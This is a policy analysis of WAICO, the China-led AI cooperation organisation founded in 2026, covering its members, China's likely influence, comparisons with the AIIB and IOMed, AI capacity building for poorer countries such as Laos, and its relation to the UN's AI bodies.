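Other sources support the list. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names the same countries for the first day except Pakistan, whose deputy prime minister signed, according to the Chinese ministry. The eight later names match those in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

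The names also show that China is one of the 29 signatories, which was unclear from the totals alone. The usual breakdown by region, repeated in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), adds up to only 28 because it leaves out Nicaragua. Its twelve Asian countries must include China, because only eleven other Asian countries signed that day.

Sources name only 37 of the 38 signatories that China counts. The unnamed state probably signed in the first half of August, since SESEC still reported 37 on 7 August and the trade news site ChinaTechNews.com reported 38 on 19 August.

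SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to 40 per cent on current figures, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

### Who is missing

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India are not on the list, and neither is any of the EU's 27 members. Oman was the only Gulf state to sign. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, which have spent far more on AI, did not. Several of the largest developing countries are also missing, including Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh, Mexico and Turkey. One of these could be the unnamed thirty-eighth signatory, though China would probably have publicised the signature of a country that large.

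This leaves WAICO with little AI capacity outside China. Starr checked the first signatories against the Global AI Index, in which the British company Tortoise Media ranks countries by their AI research, investment and use. China was second, and only three other signatories made the top 30: Malaysia at 24th, Brazil at 25th and Russia at 29th.

Many of the countries that stayed out of WAICO have joined the American-led Pax Silica. Starr's list of its 24 members includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, the UAE, Qatar and the EU. For some of them, access to American chips may be reason enough to stay out. The UAE, for example, buys advanced American chips under export licences that the US government can refuse.

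But Pax Silica doesn't explain every absence. Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Turkey were in neither group, and most governments that didn't sign have given no reason. Some may be waiting to see whether WAICO gets a budget. They would lose little by joining later, unless the early members make decisions they dislike.

### The overlap with BRICS

BRICS is a group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since expanded. Seven of its ten full members in 2025 have signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. India, Egypt and the UAE have not. This count excludes Saudi Arabia, whose BRICS membership is unclear. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group, have also signed, all except India.

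In July 2025, about three weeks before Li Qiang proposed WAICO, the BRICS leaders, including India, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. India therefore shares some of the complaints behind WAICO, such as developing countries' small role in setting rules, but it does not want to join a Chinese organisation to fix them. Because BRICS works by consensus, India can stop the group from adopting WAICO as its own project.

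Russia has been more enthusiastic, partly for commercial reasons. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models and that taking part would help "effectively promote Russian developments" abroad, Starr reports. Western sanctions have closed many markets to Russian technology companies, and WAICO's matching platform could introduce them to buyers in Africa and Asia.

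That would make Russia China's competitor within the organisation as well as its political partner. A health ministry choosing a language model through WAICO would probably compare a Russian system with cheaper and stronger Chinese ones. So Russia has a reason to want neutral rules for the platform, even if it votes with China on most other issues.

### What other signatories want

Indonesia's government hopes to gain technology through WAICO. Its deputy minister for communications and digital affairs, Angga Raka Prabowo, called WAICO "not merely a consultative forum" and linked it to "equitable technology transfer", according to Starr. The treaty is not known to promise this, since Magliveras describes no duty on any member to transfer technology. Indonesia may be disappointed, or it may use its vote to push WAICO toward technology transfer.

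Indonesia also wants to keep its options open. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister who signed the agreement, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities. Indonesia had not joined Pax Silica by then, so he was probably reassuring the Americans or leaving room to join later.

Brazil's participation seems to be part of a broader relationship with China. Forum Macao, citing a news agency, reports that Brazil signed during closer talks between the two countries on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, though these talks may not be why Brazil signed. Brazil also remains involved with Western-led bodies. It has adhered to the OECD's AI principles since 2019 and belongs to GPAI.

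Like Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI, and Serbia hosted the group's ministerial meeting in Belgrade in December 2024. Georgia was among the first states to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Kenya signed the Bletchley declaration. None of these governments is known to have left any of these groups or agreements to join WAICO, so joining does not appear to mean choosing a Chinese bloc over a Western one.

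Cameroon's telecommunications regulator, ART, gives another purpose in *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*, calling WAICO an organisation "dedicated to coordinating international public policies on AI". Russia expects a market, Indonesia expects technology, Cameroon expects policy coordination, and Serbia has spoken of joint research. The treaty is broad enough that they could all sign without agreeing on which of these comes first, but a small budget will force the Council to decide.

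#### Kazakhstan, in both camps

Kazakhstan is the only named country on both lists, as Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* also notes. It was the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by Assel Bitabar for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Pax Silica, the American initiative, is mostly about supply chains, and Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need. WAICO offers it a vote and perhaps a regional office. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and has long-standing reasons to avoid depending on either of them or on the United States.

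The draft American letter warning partners against joining competing initiatives put this strategy at risk. But the letter was still unsent in mid-August, and in November *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described two partnerships, so Kazakhstan had apparently not had to choose by then. If it does have to choose, its decision will reveal more about WAICO's value to its members than the July speeches did, because members have so far given up almost nothing to join.

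#### Thailand, which came but did not sign

Thailand had not signed, but its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. In a July 2026 notice, Thailand's foreign ministry reports that he praised China's leadership in AI and said Thailand was ready to work closely with China, especially against cross-border crime and online scams. The ministry describes the conference as a platform for putting WAICO into effect but doesn't explain why Thailand didn't sign.

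Thailand is unlikely to have delayed joining out of hostility to China, since it sent both its prime minister and its foreign minister. Pax Silica doesn't explain the delay either, because Thailand wasn't a member. The delay may be procedural, since Thailand's constitution requires parliament to approve some kinds of treaty, or the government may have wanted the cooperation without another membership fee. Either way, the number of signatories understates how many governments are willing to work with China on AI, and a government can get much of what China offers without joining.

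### How China could control WAICO

China formally has one of 38 votes. Its influence is more likely to come from what happens before a vote and from who supplies the money, staff and technology.

China proposed WAICO and invited others to sign its treaty, and no public record shows that another government changed the draft. This gave China a large say over the organisation's purposes. That advantage may fade because the Council still has to write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, which will affect daily work more than the treaty's general aims will. It won't fade much if China and a few allies write those rules before most signatories have ratified the treaty.

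Xinhua reports that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, calls China the organisation's initiator and host. A country that hosts an organisation's headquarters controls visas, and can make it hard for a critic or an unwelcome official to attend a meeting. In 1988 the United States, as the UN's host, refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

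WAICO's location in Shanghai also restricts its access to foreign AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and the country's internet controls block many foreign services. Unless WAICO negotiates an exemption and finds a supplier willing to serve it, its staff will find Chinese models much easier to test and recommend than American ones, even if nobody orders them to favour Chinese products.

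The scale for members' contributions limits how much China must pay, but it may not limit how much China gives voluntarily. A young organisation that relies on one government for its building, equipment and first projects will find it hard to refuse that government's suggestions. China has not published what it is paying. The share of WAICO's projects that depends on Chinese grants will be a better sign of China's influence than the assessed budget.

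The head of the Secretariat will probably have more daily influence than the chair of the Council, which meets once a year. SESEC wrote in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Until it does, Chinese ministries are doing the leaders' work.

**Technology** is probably China's strongest source of influence. The matching platform can only offer what suppliers have, and China has by far the most to supply of any member. Malaysia, a major exporter of AI hardware, could provide some equipment, and Brazil and Russia some software. Even if every procedure were neutral, most projects would probably use Chinese models or cloud services, because most companies that could compete with them are in countries that stayed out.

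#### What the votes allow

The voting rule makes it easier for China to block a proposal than to pass one. In a full session of 38 members, a disputed proposal needs 26 votes, so 13 can defeat it. If the nine members that also belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation voted together, China would need only four more votes to block a proposal, and could probably find them among countries such as Cuba, Laos, Cambodia and Venezuela. To pass one, it would need 17 more votes, which it could not get without much of Africa or several large states such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

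Low attendance would make this easier. With only 26 members present, 18 votes are enough, so the nine would need nine partners. China can also get members to attend more easily than its opponents can, because nearly every member has an embassy in Beijing.

These nine governments won't always agree. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan guard their independence, and Russia wants to sell its own models. The exercise only shows how the rule works. China can probably block decisions it strongly dislikes, but it needs broad support for decisions it wants. The other members could therefore refuse a Chinese standard or amend a budget, but they would find it much harder to make WAICO do something China opposed, such as publish a comparison of how models answer political questions.

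On present evidence, China will largely determine what WAICO offers, at least at first, while the members keep real power over what it adopts in their name. Critics are right about China's influence but tend to overlook the members' power. However, the power to refuse is of little use to a small country that wants the equipment and has no other supplier.

### Two earlier organisations that China founded

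China has created international organisations before, and two are useful comparisons. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in Beijing lends money for roads, power and other infrastructure. The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong helps states and companies settle disputes by negotiation.

| | AIIB | IOMed | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty signed | 29 June 2015, by 50 of 57 founding members | 30 May 2025, by 33 states | 16 July 2026, by 29 states |
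| Needed for entry into force | 10 ratifications, from states with at least half the initial capital | 3 ratifications | 3 ratifications |
| How members decide | Votes mostly follow capital; China has about 26% | Every member has a seat on the governing council | One vote per member |
| Opened | 16 January 2016, after 201 days | 20 October 2025, after 143 days | Not known to have opened |
| Growth | From 57 to about 110 members by 2025 | From 33 to 37 signatories by its opening | From 29 to 38 signatories in about a month |
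| Head | Two presidents, both Chinese | A former Hong Kong justice secretary | Not named |

WAICO would have to open on 6 December 2026 to match IOMed's pace, or in early February 2027 to match the AIIB's. Missing either date would not mean much, because WAICO had no public equivalent of the preparatory work behind those two organizations. IOMed had a preparatory office in Hong Kong for more than two years before its treaty was signed, and the AIIB's founding members negotiated their treaty for months and set up an interim secretariat.

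WAICO's ratifications are a little more worrying. IOMed had eight when it opened. About as long after signing, WAICO has two known domestic approvals, from China and Russia. WAICO has gained signatures faster than IOMed did, so governments seem happy to sign but slower to ratify. Reports may also have missed some approvals, because parliaments in small countries get little foreign coverage.

#### What made the AIIB grow

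China would most like WAICO to repeat the AIIB's growth, but that is probably also the hardest outcome to repeat. The American government discouraged its allies from joining the AIIB, but the United Kingdom announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. India was also a founding member. These countries joined because the bank planned to have $100 billion in capital, and they expected influence over its loans and business for their companies. WAICO has nothing comparable to offer a rich country, and no member of the G7 has joined.

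IOMed is the closer match. Like WAICO, it has a low threshold for starting, modest duties for members and little money to distribute. Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba were among its first signatories, and all seven have signed the WAICO agreement. WAICO has also attracted Brazil, Russia and South Africa, none of which signed the mediation treaty at its launch, so it seems to appeal to more than the governments that reliably join Chinese initiatives. IOMed is too new to show whether such a body keeps its members interested.

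The two comparison bodies support at most a weak expectation that China will get WAICO running, probably during 2027, and that its early members will mostly be developing countries. Two cases are very few, and because both bodies opened, they can't show how often Chinese proposals of this kind stall.

#### What they suggest about control

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank gives China more formal power than WAICO does. The bank's most important decisions, such as electing the president or raising more capital, need three quarters of the votes, so China can block them with its 26 per cent. In 2023 a Canadian who ran the bank's communications resigned, saying that the Communist Party dominated it, and Canada froze its work with the bank. The bank denied the charge, and its internal review found no evidence for it.

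The bank's lending suggests that it isn't simply a tool of Chinese policy. The bank's largest borrower has been India, a rival with which China has had deadly border clashes. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its business in Russia and Belarus, although both governments were friendly to China.

It had good financial reasons to do so. The AIIB raises much of its money by selling bonds, so it needs a high credit rating, and its European shareholders can object as members. WAICO has no bondholders and no Western members. If China pressured WAICO's Secretariat, any resistance would have to come from governments such as Brazil's and Indonesia's, which also want Chinese investment.

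The choice of leader will be an early clue to how much China controls WAICO. A Chinese head is the safest guess, because Chinese candidates have led both the AIIB and IOMed, but it isn't inevitable. The New Development Bank is also based in Shanghai, and it has had presidents from India and Brazil. However, the bank's founders, the five original BRICS countries, hold equal shares, and the presidency rotates among them under its rules. WAICO's members have yet to show that they have agreed on anything similar.

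## What it could give poorer countries

Many signatories would probably accept a Chinese head if WAICO brought them technology they could not otherwise afford. Even an Asia Times commentary that is wary of China's motives says an offer of training and cooperation centres "addresses a real gap". To decide for itself how to use AI, a country needs trained people, models, computing power, data in its own languages, and rules. China has given figures for very little of this.

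### What China has promised

Xi's July speech contains the only promises with numbers: the 5,000 training places, the MAZU weather-warning system for 30 countries, and the AI application centres China will develop with six regional groups. Xi gave no budget, opening date or city for the centres. The pledge to develop them is not entirely new, because China already had an AI centre with BRICS and, according to Yao, a published plan for one with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

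On the same day, the NDRC, China's planning agency, published an eight-part action plan for international cooperation on AI. The full text, as printed by Yicai, covers far more than the speech but contains no amounts, deadlines or places, and it doesn't name WAICO. *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, nevertheless calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". That reading is reasonable because the NDRC is helping to set up WAICO and the plan repeats the treaty's language about coordinating strategies, rules and standards.

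The table combines the two documents.

| Need | Promised with a number | Promised in general terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 5,000 places in five years | Joint training of specialists; shared skills certificates |
| Open-weight models | None | Shared models and tools; support for adapting them locally |
| Computing power | None | Affordable computing services for developing countries; linked facilities; green power |
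| Data | None | Jointly built text collections in many languages; cross-border "data spaces" in some fields |
| Help with rules | None | Coordinated standards; ethical guidelines; shared safety practice |
| Ready-made uses | MAZU for 30 countries; centres with six regional groups | AI in health, education, farming and government |

(A data space lets organisations use each other's data under agreed controls. Hospitals in two countries might train a model on both sets of X-rays without either handing over its files.)

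Agreements signed at that week's closing ceremony covered 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion), according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Those projects are investments, so their cost had already been worked out. Nobody has published a comparable figure for what developing countries will receive.

Even the pledge on MAZU is ambiguous. Yao reports that by April 2026, three months before the speech, China had installed the system in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 countries were using applications based on it over the internet. The promise to "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU could mean roughly quadrupling the number of countries where it is installed, or, if use over the internet counts, it could be a target China had met before Xi announced it. The difference matters to a small country because a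 local installation can draw on the country's own weather stations and flood maps, while a general service may not.

### China's record since 2024

China's 2024 UN General Assembly resolution encourages states to help each other build AI capacity but does not require anyone to pay for anything. It was followed mostly by short courses for officials.

China's foreign ministry held its second workshop over six days in May 2025 (Zhao, *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*, 2025). The third opened that October (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai*, 2025), and Yao gives its attendance. China's science ministry ran a separate two-week programme in April 2026 (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program*, 2026). The centre belongs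 to Fudan University, and Yao is its secretary-general. The fourth workshop took place in September, Yicai reported.

| Course | Dates | Place | Participants | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second workshop | 12–17 May 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | 37 | 35 |
| Third workshop | Opened 20 October 2025 | East China Normal University, Shanghai | 38 | 21 |
| Science ministry programme | 11–25 April 2026 | Shanghai | 21 | 12 |
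| Fourth workshop | 7–12 September 2026 | Peking University, Beijing | Not reported | More than 30 |

The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the fourth workshop a first step in delivering the 5,000 places, Xinhua reported. China would need 125 workshops of about 40 people each to fill them in five years, or 25 a year. The foreign ministry held three in the 17 months to September 2026. China can still reach the target, because other ministries and universities also run courses and the pledge doesn't say how long a place must last. But without a minimum length, the number of places is a poor measure of the help. If every place were for one week, 5,000 places would add up to about 96 years of study, the same as 48 two-year master's degrees.

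In a week, an official who has to write a national AI strategy could learn a good deal and make useful contacts. The third workshop covered development, ethics, governance, industry and education, and included visits to companies and research institutes. But a week is too short to train an engineer to keep a hospital's system running. At the opening of the fourth workshop, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that capacity building should give countries the underlying ability to develop on their own, Yicai reported. China would need to offer longer courses to meet that standard.

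Chinese companies and universities have offered larger or more specialised programmes. Huawei agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, and Chinese institutions helped train a first group of 125 teachers in Colombia, according to Yao. Neither country is known to have signed the WAICO treaty.

A network of universities and research centres may last longer than the seminars. The UN promoted it, and its members launched it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). By mid-July more than 20 countries, including China, had joined, Caixin Global reported. Members presented it at WAIC on 17 July. Each member puts what it can provide on a "contribution list", and the network matches the offers with needs, according to Joseph Wafula, a Kenyan computer scientist quoted in the Center for Global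 AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Kenya is among the first places to try this. WAICO's matching platform would be similar, although governments would own it and companies could presumably offer products through it.

The Chinese accounts give little evidence of how much good all this has done. They mostly count participants, countries and agreements, and don't report what the officials did differently afterwards or whether the projects still ran a year later. Zhao quotes foreign officials praising China's leadership, but they were speaking on the opening day of a workshop. *China's Proposal Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, quotes Jason Slater of the UN Industrial Development Organization calling the 5,000 places "highly aligned" with his agency's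 objectives, which is a judgement about aims. Yao, who is generally enthusiastic, concedes that only continued operation will test some of the platforms and projects.

Yao does give a few results for individual products. He writes that a Chinese company's system, which uses drones to find ripe fruit, raised yields on oil palm plantations in Malaysia by more than 10 per cent. He doesn't say how the gain was measured or what the plantations were compared with, so the figure shows little more than that the system is promising.

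### What a free model still needs

China is strongest in open-weight models. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month lag hardly matters to a ministry that wants to translate leaflets or sort applications.

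People outside China have already built a lot on these models. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, puts total downloads of Chinese open-source models above 10 billion, but downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Yao reports that developers have derived 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series, which is better evidence. For example, a team in Uganda used Qwen to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages.

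Anyone can download the model weights, so Uganda, which has not signed the WAICO treaty, didn't need to sign it to get them. WAICO can add little by offering the weights again and would have to help with things the download doesn't include.

Hardware is the most obvious of these. An open-weight model comes as a very large file of numbers. A computer has to run the text through those numbers again for each token it writes, so it needs enough fast memory to hold the file and must be able to read it quickly. For example, Qwen3-32B, which Singapore's national AI programme adapted for Southeast Asian languages, has 32 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second gets through the file about 62 times a second, so it can write at most 62 tokens a second for one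 person. Several people can share the card, because a single pass through the file can add a token to each of their answers.

That would be enough for an office, but a national service needs data-centre chips, cooling, a steady electricity supply and a connection that reaches its users. It also needs staff to link the model to existing records, check its answers, repair security holes and restart it when something fails. Zhao Houlin, a former head of the UN's telecommunications agency, listed broadband, electricity, cloud computing and digital skills as priorities for investment, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026).

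China can less easily give away computing power than models, because its own companies are short of advanced chips and would want any that it sent abroad. American export rules have long limited what they can buy, and many rented capacity in other countries instead. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

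The new rule could also complicate WAICO's projects. If several members shared a data centre with American chips and rented spare capacity to a Chinese company to cover the running costs, they might need a licence from the US government. Chinese chips avoid that problem, and a Malaysian company already runs Chinese models on them. But these chips are generally slower than American ones and in heavy demand in China.

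This may be why the action plan promises "affordable computing" without specifying an amount. The cloud projects Yao lists are mostly commercial. The only one he gives a dollar figure for is Tencent's investment of more than $150 million in Saudi Arabia, a rich country that has not signed the treaty.

### Laos as an example

Laos, one of the poorer signatories, signed the treaty on the first day. It has nearly eight million people. Lao is the official language, but a large share of the population grew up speaking Khmu, Hmong or another language. Laos exports most of the electricity it generates, much of it from hydropower dams.

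Laos has also received more Chinese help with AI than most countries. Through a joint centre with China, it is building computing facilities, a base for developing Lao-language models, and tools for particular industries. LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao text, came out in September 2025, ten months before WAICO's treaty existed. Yao doesn't give the centre's computing capacity, so it is unclear how many people LaoAI could serve.

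Suppose 10,000 health workers in Laos each ask a model 20 questions a day and get 500-token answers. That makes 100 million tokens a day, or about 3,500 a second over eight working hours. Models trained mostly on English and Chinese tend to split Lao script into many more tokens. If Lao takes three times as many, the service would need to produce about 10,400 a second. If one data-centre chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second across many users, Laos would need 11 chips. Two ordinary servers with eight chips each would cover that with five chips to spare, and would draw about 20 kilowatts.

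All these inputs are invented, and busy periods would need more capacity. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the service would need only ten servers and about 100 kilowatts, a tiny amount of power for an electricity exporter like Laos. China could supply the servers despite its own chip shortage. So a first Lao health service would probably not fail for lack of chips or power in the capital, although villages with poor connections could still be unable to use it.

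It could easily fail for lack of people and data. Divided evenly among roughly 130 developing countries, the 5,000 training places come to fewer than 40 for Laos, or about eight a year. If each lasts a week, that won't be enough training to staff even a small technical team. Laos would gain more from a programme that sent ten of its engineers abroad for a year, and then paid them enough to stay in government, than from all its week-long places.

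Data is harder still. Chuor Porchourng, a researcher at a Cambodian technology academy, told the July forum that obstacles to capacity building include a shortage of infrastructure, cultural bias in training data, and the difficulty of producing good local content quickly, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Laos faces the same difficulties on a smaller scale, with far less text online in Lao than in Thai or Vietnamese, and very little in Khmu. Somebody has to record speech, scan books, and pay nurses and teachers to mark wrong answers. That work is slow and needs local speakers, but it is not expensive by AI standards, and nobody else will do it for a market this small.

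To change anything in Laos, WAICO would have to provide something the Chinese–Lao centre does not. It could fund Khmu and Hmong data that Laos would own, or bring in engineers from Malaysia, which has built its own models. It could also pay for a public test of how often LaoAI and its competitors answer medical questions correctly in Lao.

Other sources of help cover different parts of the problem. The UN network can put Lao universities in touch with others, but the UN's planned fund for AI was still only a proposal in July. The World Bank can pay for things AI depends on, such as power lines, broadband and digital records, and Laos qualifies for its cheapest finance. But the bank's projects often take years to prepare, and Laos is already deep in debt. The United States offers packages of American chips, models and services under an export programme that President Trump ordered in July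 2025. The packages are for sale, with government finance for some buyers. US rules from 2023 also required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Laos.

The known terms of the treaty do not stop Laos from combining offers from different sources. It could run a Chinese model on a network financed by the World Bank and train its staff through the UN. Laos would need officials who can compare the offers, which is another reason to value even short courses.

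### Depending on one supplier

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives China a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning its chips, cloud services and models. Laos would start from a weak position because China is already by far its largest foreign creditor, and a Chinese state company has a majority stake in the firm that runs its high-voltage grid.

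The usual reply is that a country can run an open-weight model on its own machines and change it as it likes, which is true of the model itself. Once a ministry has copied the weights, nobody can take them back, and the model will work without sending anything to China. Countries can also switch models. As Yao notes, Singapore's programme built its earlier regional models on Meta's Llama and then moved to Qwen. It could presumably move again. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, which several observers think possible, users could keep the old versions and turn to American open models that are only a few months behind.

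Laos, however, has far fewer engineers than Singapore, and the model is the easiest part of an AI system to replace. In Cambodia a company called ByteDC has launched a "sovereign cloud" for government departments and banks, built on Huawei's software. The data stay in Cambodia, but the customers rely on Huawei for updates and, in practice, for much of the expertise. If Huawei raised its prices, they would have to move databases, rewrite programs and retrain staff to leave. Chips cause a similar problem, because software written for Huawei's chips often needs changes before it runs well on Nvidia's.

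In a report from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Chinese scholars recommend "non-lock-in" clauses in cooperation agreements and a fund financed by many countries. The clauses could require a supplier to hand over data in formats that others can read, document the system fully and help the customer switch to a competitor. The fund would matter as much, because a government that receives a grant from one country usually spends it on that country's products.

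WAICO's Council could make these terms a condition of every project that goes through the organisation. This would require few resources and give small members terms they can't easily get in direct talks with Huawei or Alibaba. Chinese companies would lose some advantage, so China's vote on such a proposal would help show whether it is willing to accept that loss. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI researcher who welcomes China's proposals, told the July forum that developing countries first need to become better negotiators.

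According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wants someone to collect what developing countries have learned from building data centres, so that the next government to build one can judge budgets, technical options, suppliers and consultants. WAICO could write such a guide, but China hosts it, and Chinese companies would be among the main suppliers to assess. A government such as Laos's would have more reason to trust a guide that Kenya or Brazil had written from its own spending records.

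## What it means for UN work and for the risks of advanced AI

The UN's two new AI bodies could not easily write that guide either, because the UN Panel assesses scientific evidence and the UN Dialogue is a two-day meeting. WAICO could support them by doing practical work they can't. It could also become the place where some governments settle AI questions before the UN discusses them.

### What the UN Panel and Dialogue have done

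The General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a large majority, over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The membership list in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) nevertheless includes scientists from the United States, as well as from China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

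The Panel published that report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. According to Brookings' summary, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The amount of software work that AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. According to United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

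The Panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait for it to be clear. The co-chairs still declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work. The first full report will follow in 2027.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, although Brookings describes all 193 as sitting at the same table. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

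The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It binds nobody, and governments did not negotiate it line by line. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use and shape it as well as access to it.
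- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide who benefits.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" because every country belongs to it.

WAICO's supporters could agree with nearly all of this, although the treaty's listed purposes leave out human rights.

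*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the meeting as a rare opportunity while other channels for cooperation are shrinking. Experts convened by Brookings on 23 July were also mostly positive. Several called it the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

The preparations for the Dialogue may be more informative about WAICO than the meeting itself. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first. Only governments sit on WAICO's Council. If they bring the same priorities to Shanghai, no Council member will have safety as its main concern, and the organisation will spend its first years on training and access.

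The Dialogue's future is uncertain. It will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Experts at the Brookings discussion noted that its current mandate covers only that one further session, while the Panel's mandate runs for three years.

### What "convergence" commits WAICO to

One of WAICO's functions under Article 3 is to promote convergence with the UN process on AI. This could mean that WAICO adjusts its guidelines to fit what the UN produces, or that its members take guidelines they wrote in Shanghai to the UN and ask other countries to accept them. Magliveras describes no procedure for either, such as a yearly report to the General Assembly or a UN seat at Council meetings. The chair's statement from the July conference, as printed by Jiemian, promises only that WAICO will "maintain communication" with other international organisations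 and explore forms of cooperation.

Magliveras expects that if WAICO produces rules, the UN will find it hard to ignore. He asks how the UN could then keep it out of the Dialogue, and how the Panel could draft a legal instrument on AI without building on WAICO's work. The first question is reasonable, since the Dialogue already admits companies and other organisations. But the Panel is unlikely to draft a legal instrument, since it won't even make recommendations.

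Chinese officials continue to say that the UN comes first. At the end of July, two weeks after the signing, the Chinese ambassador in New York, Fu Cong, said that China would consult other countries through the UN on major questions about AI governance (China Daily, 2026). Xi's wording was weaker. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he asks countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations", while the chair's statement gives the UN "the central role". One adjective in a translated summary is weak evidence of a real difference. It matters more that none of these officials has explained which questions belong at the UN and which belong at WAICO.

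### Practical help or a Chinese caucus?

Supporters can describe a sensible division of labour in which the Panel supplies evidence, the Dialogue lets everyone talk, and WAICO pays for courses and projects that neither UN body has the money or staff to run. One expert at the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, and WAICO could be one of them.

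If this view is right, WAICO's members should keep disagreeing with each other at the UN about as much as before. WAICO's courses should draw on the Panel's findings, and its projects should connect with the UN's training network. China should also be willing to contribute to the UN's proposed AI fund, because a strong UN would not threaten an organisation that does something different.

Critics expect China to use WAICO to agree on positions with its members and then bring them to the UN, as Basu predicted in May. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk 2026) describes Chinese diplomats as already on the offensive there. If these critics are right, members' statements at the May 2027 Dialogue are likely to share phrases that first appeared in WAICO or Chinese documents. Members are also likely to press the co-chairs to weaken the point about human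 rights, even members such as Brazil that have supported human rights language in the past.

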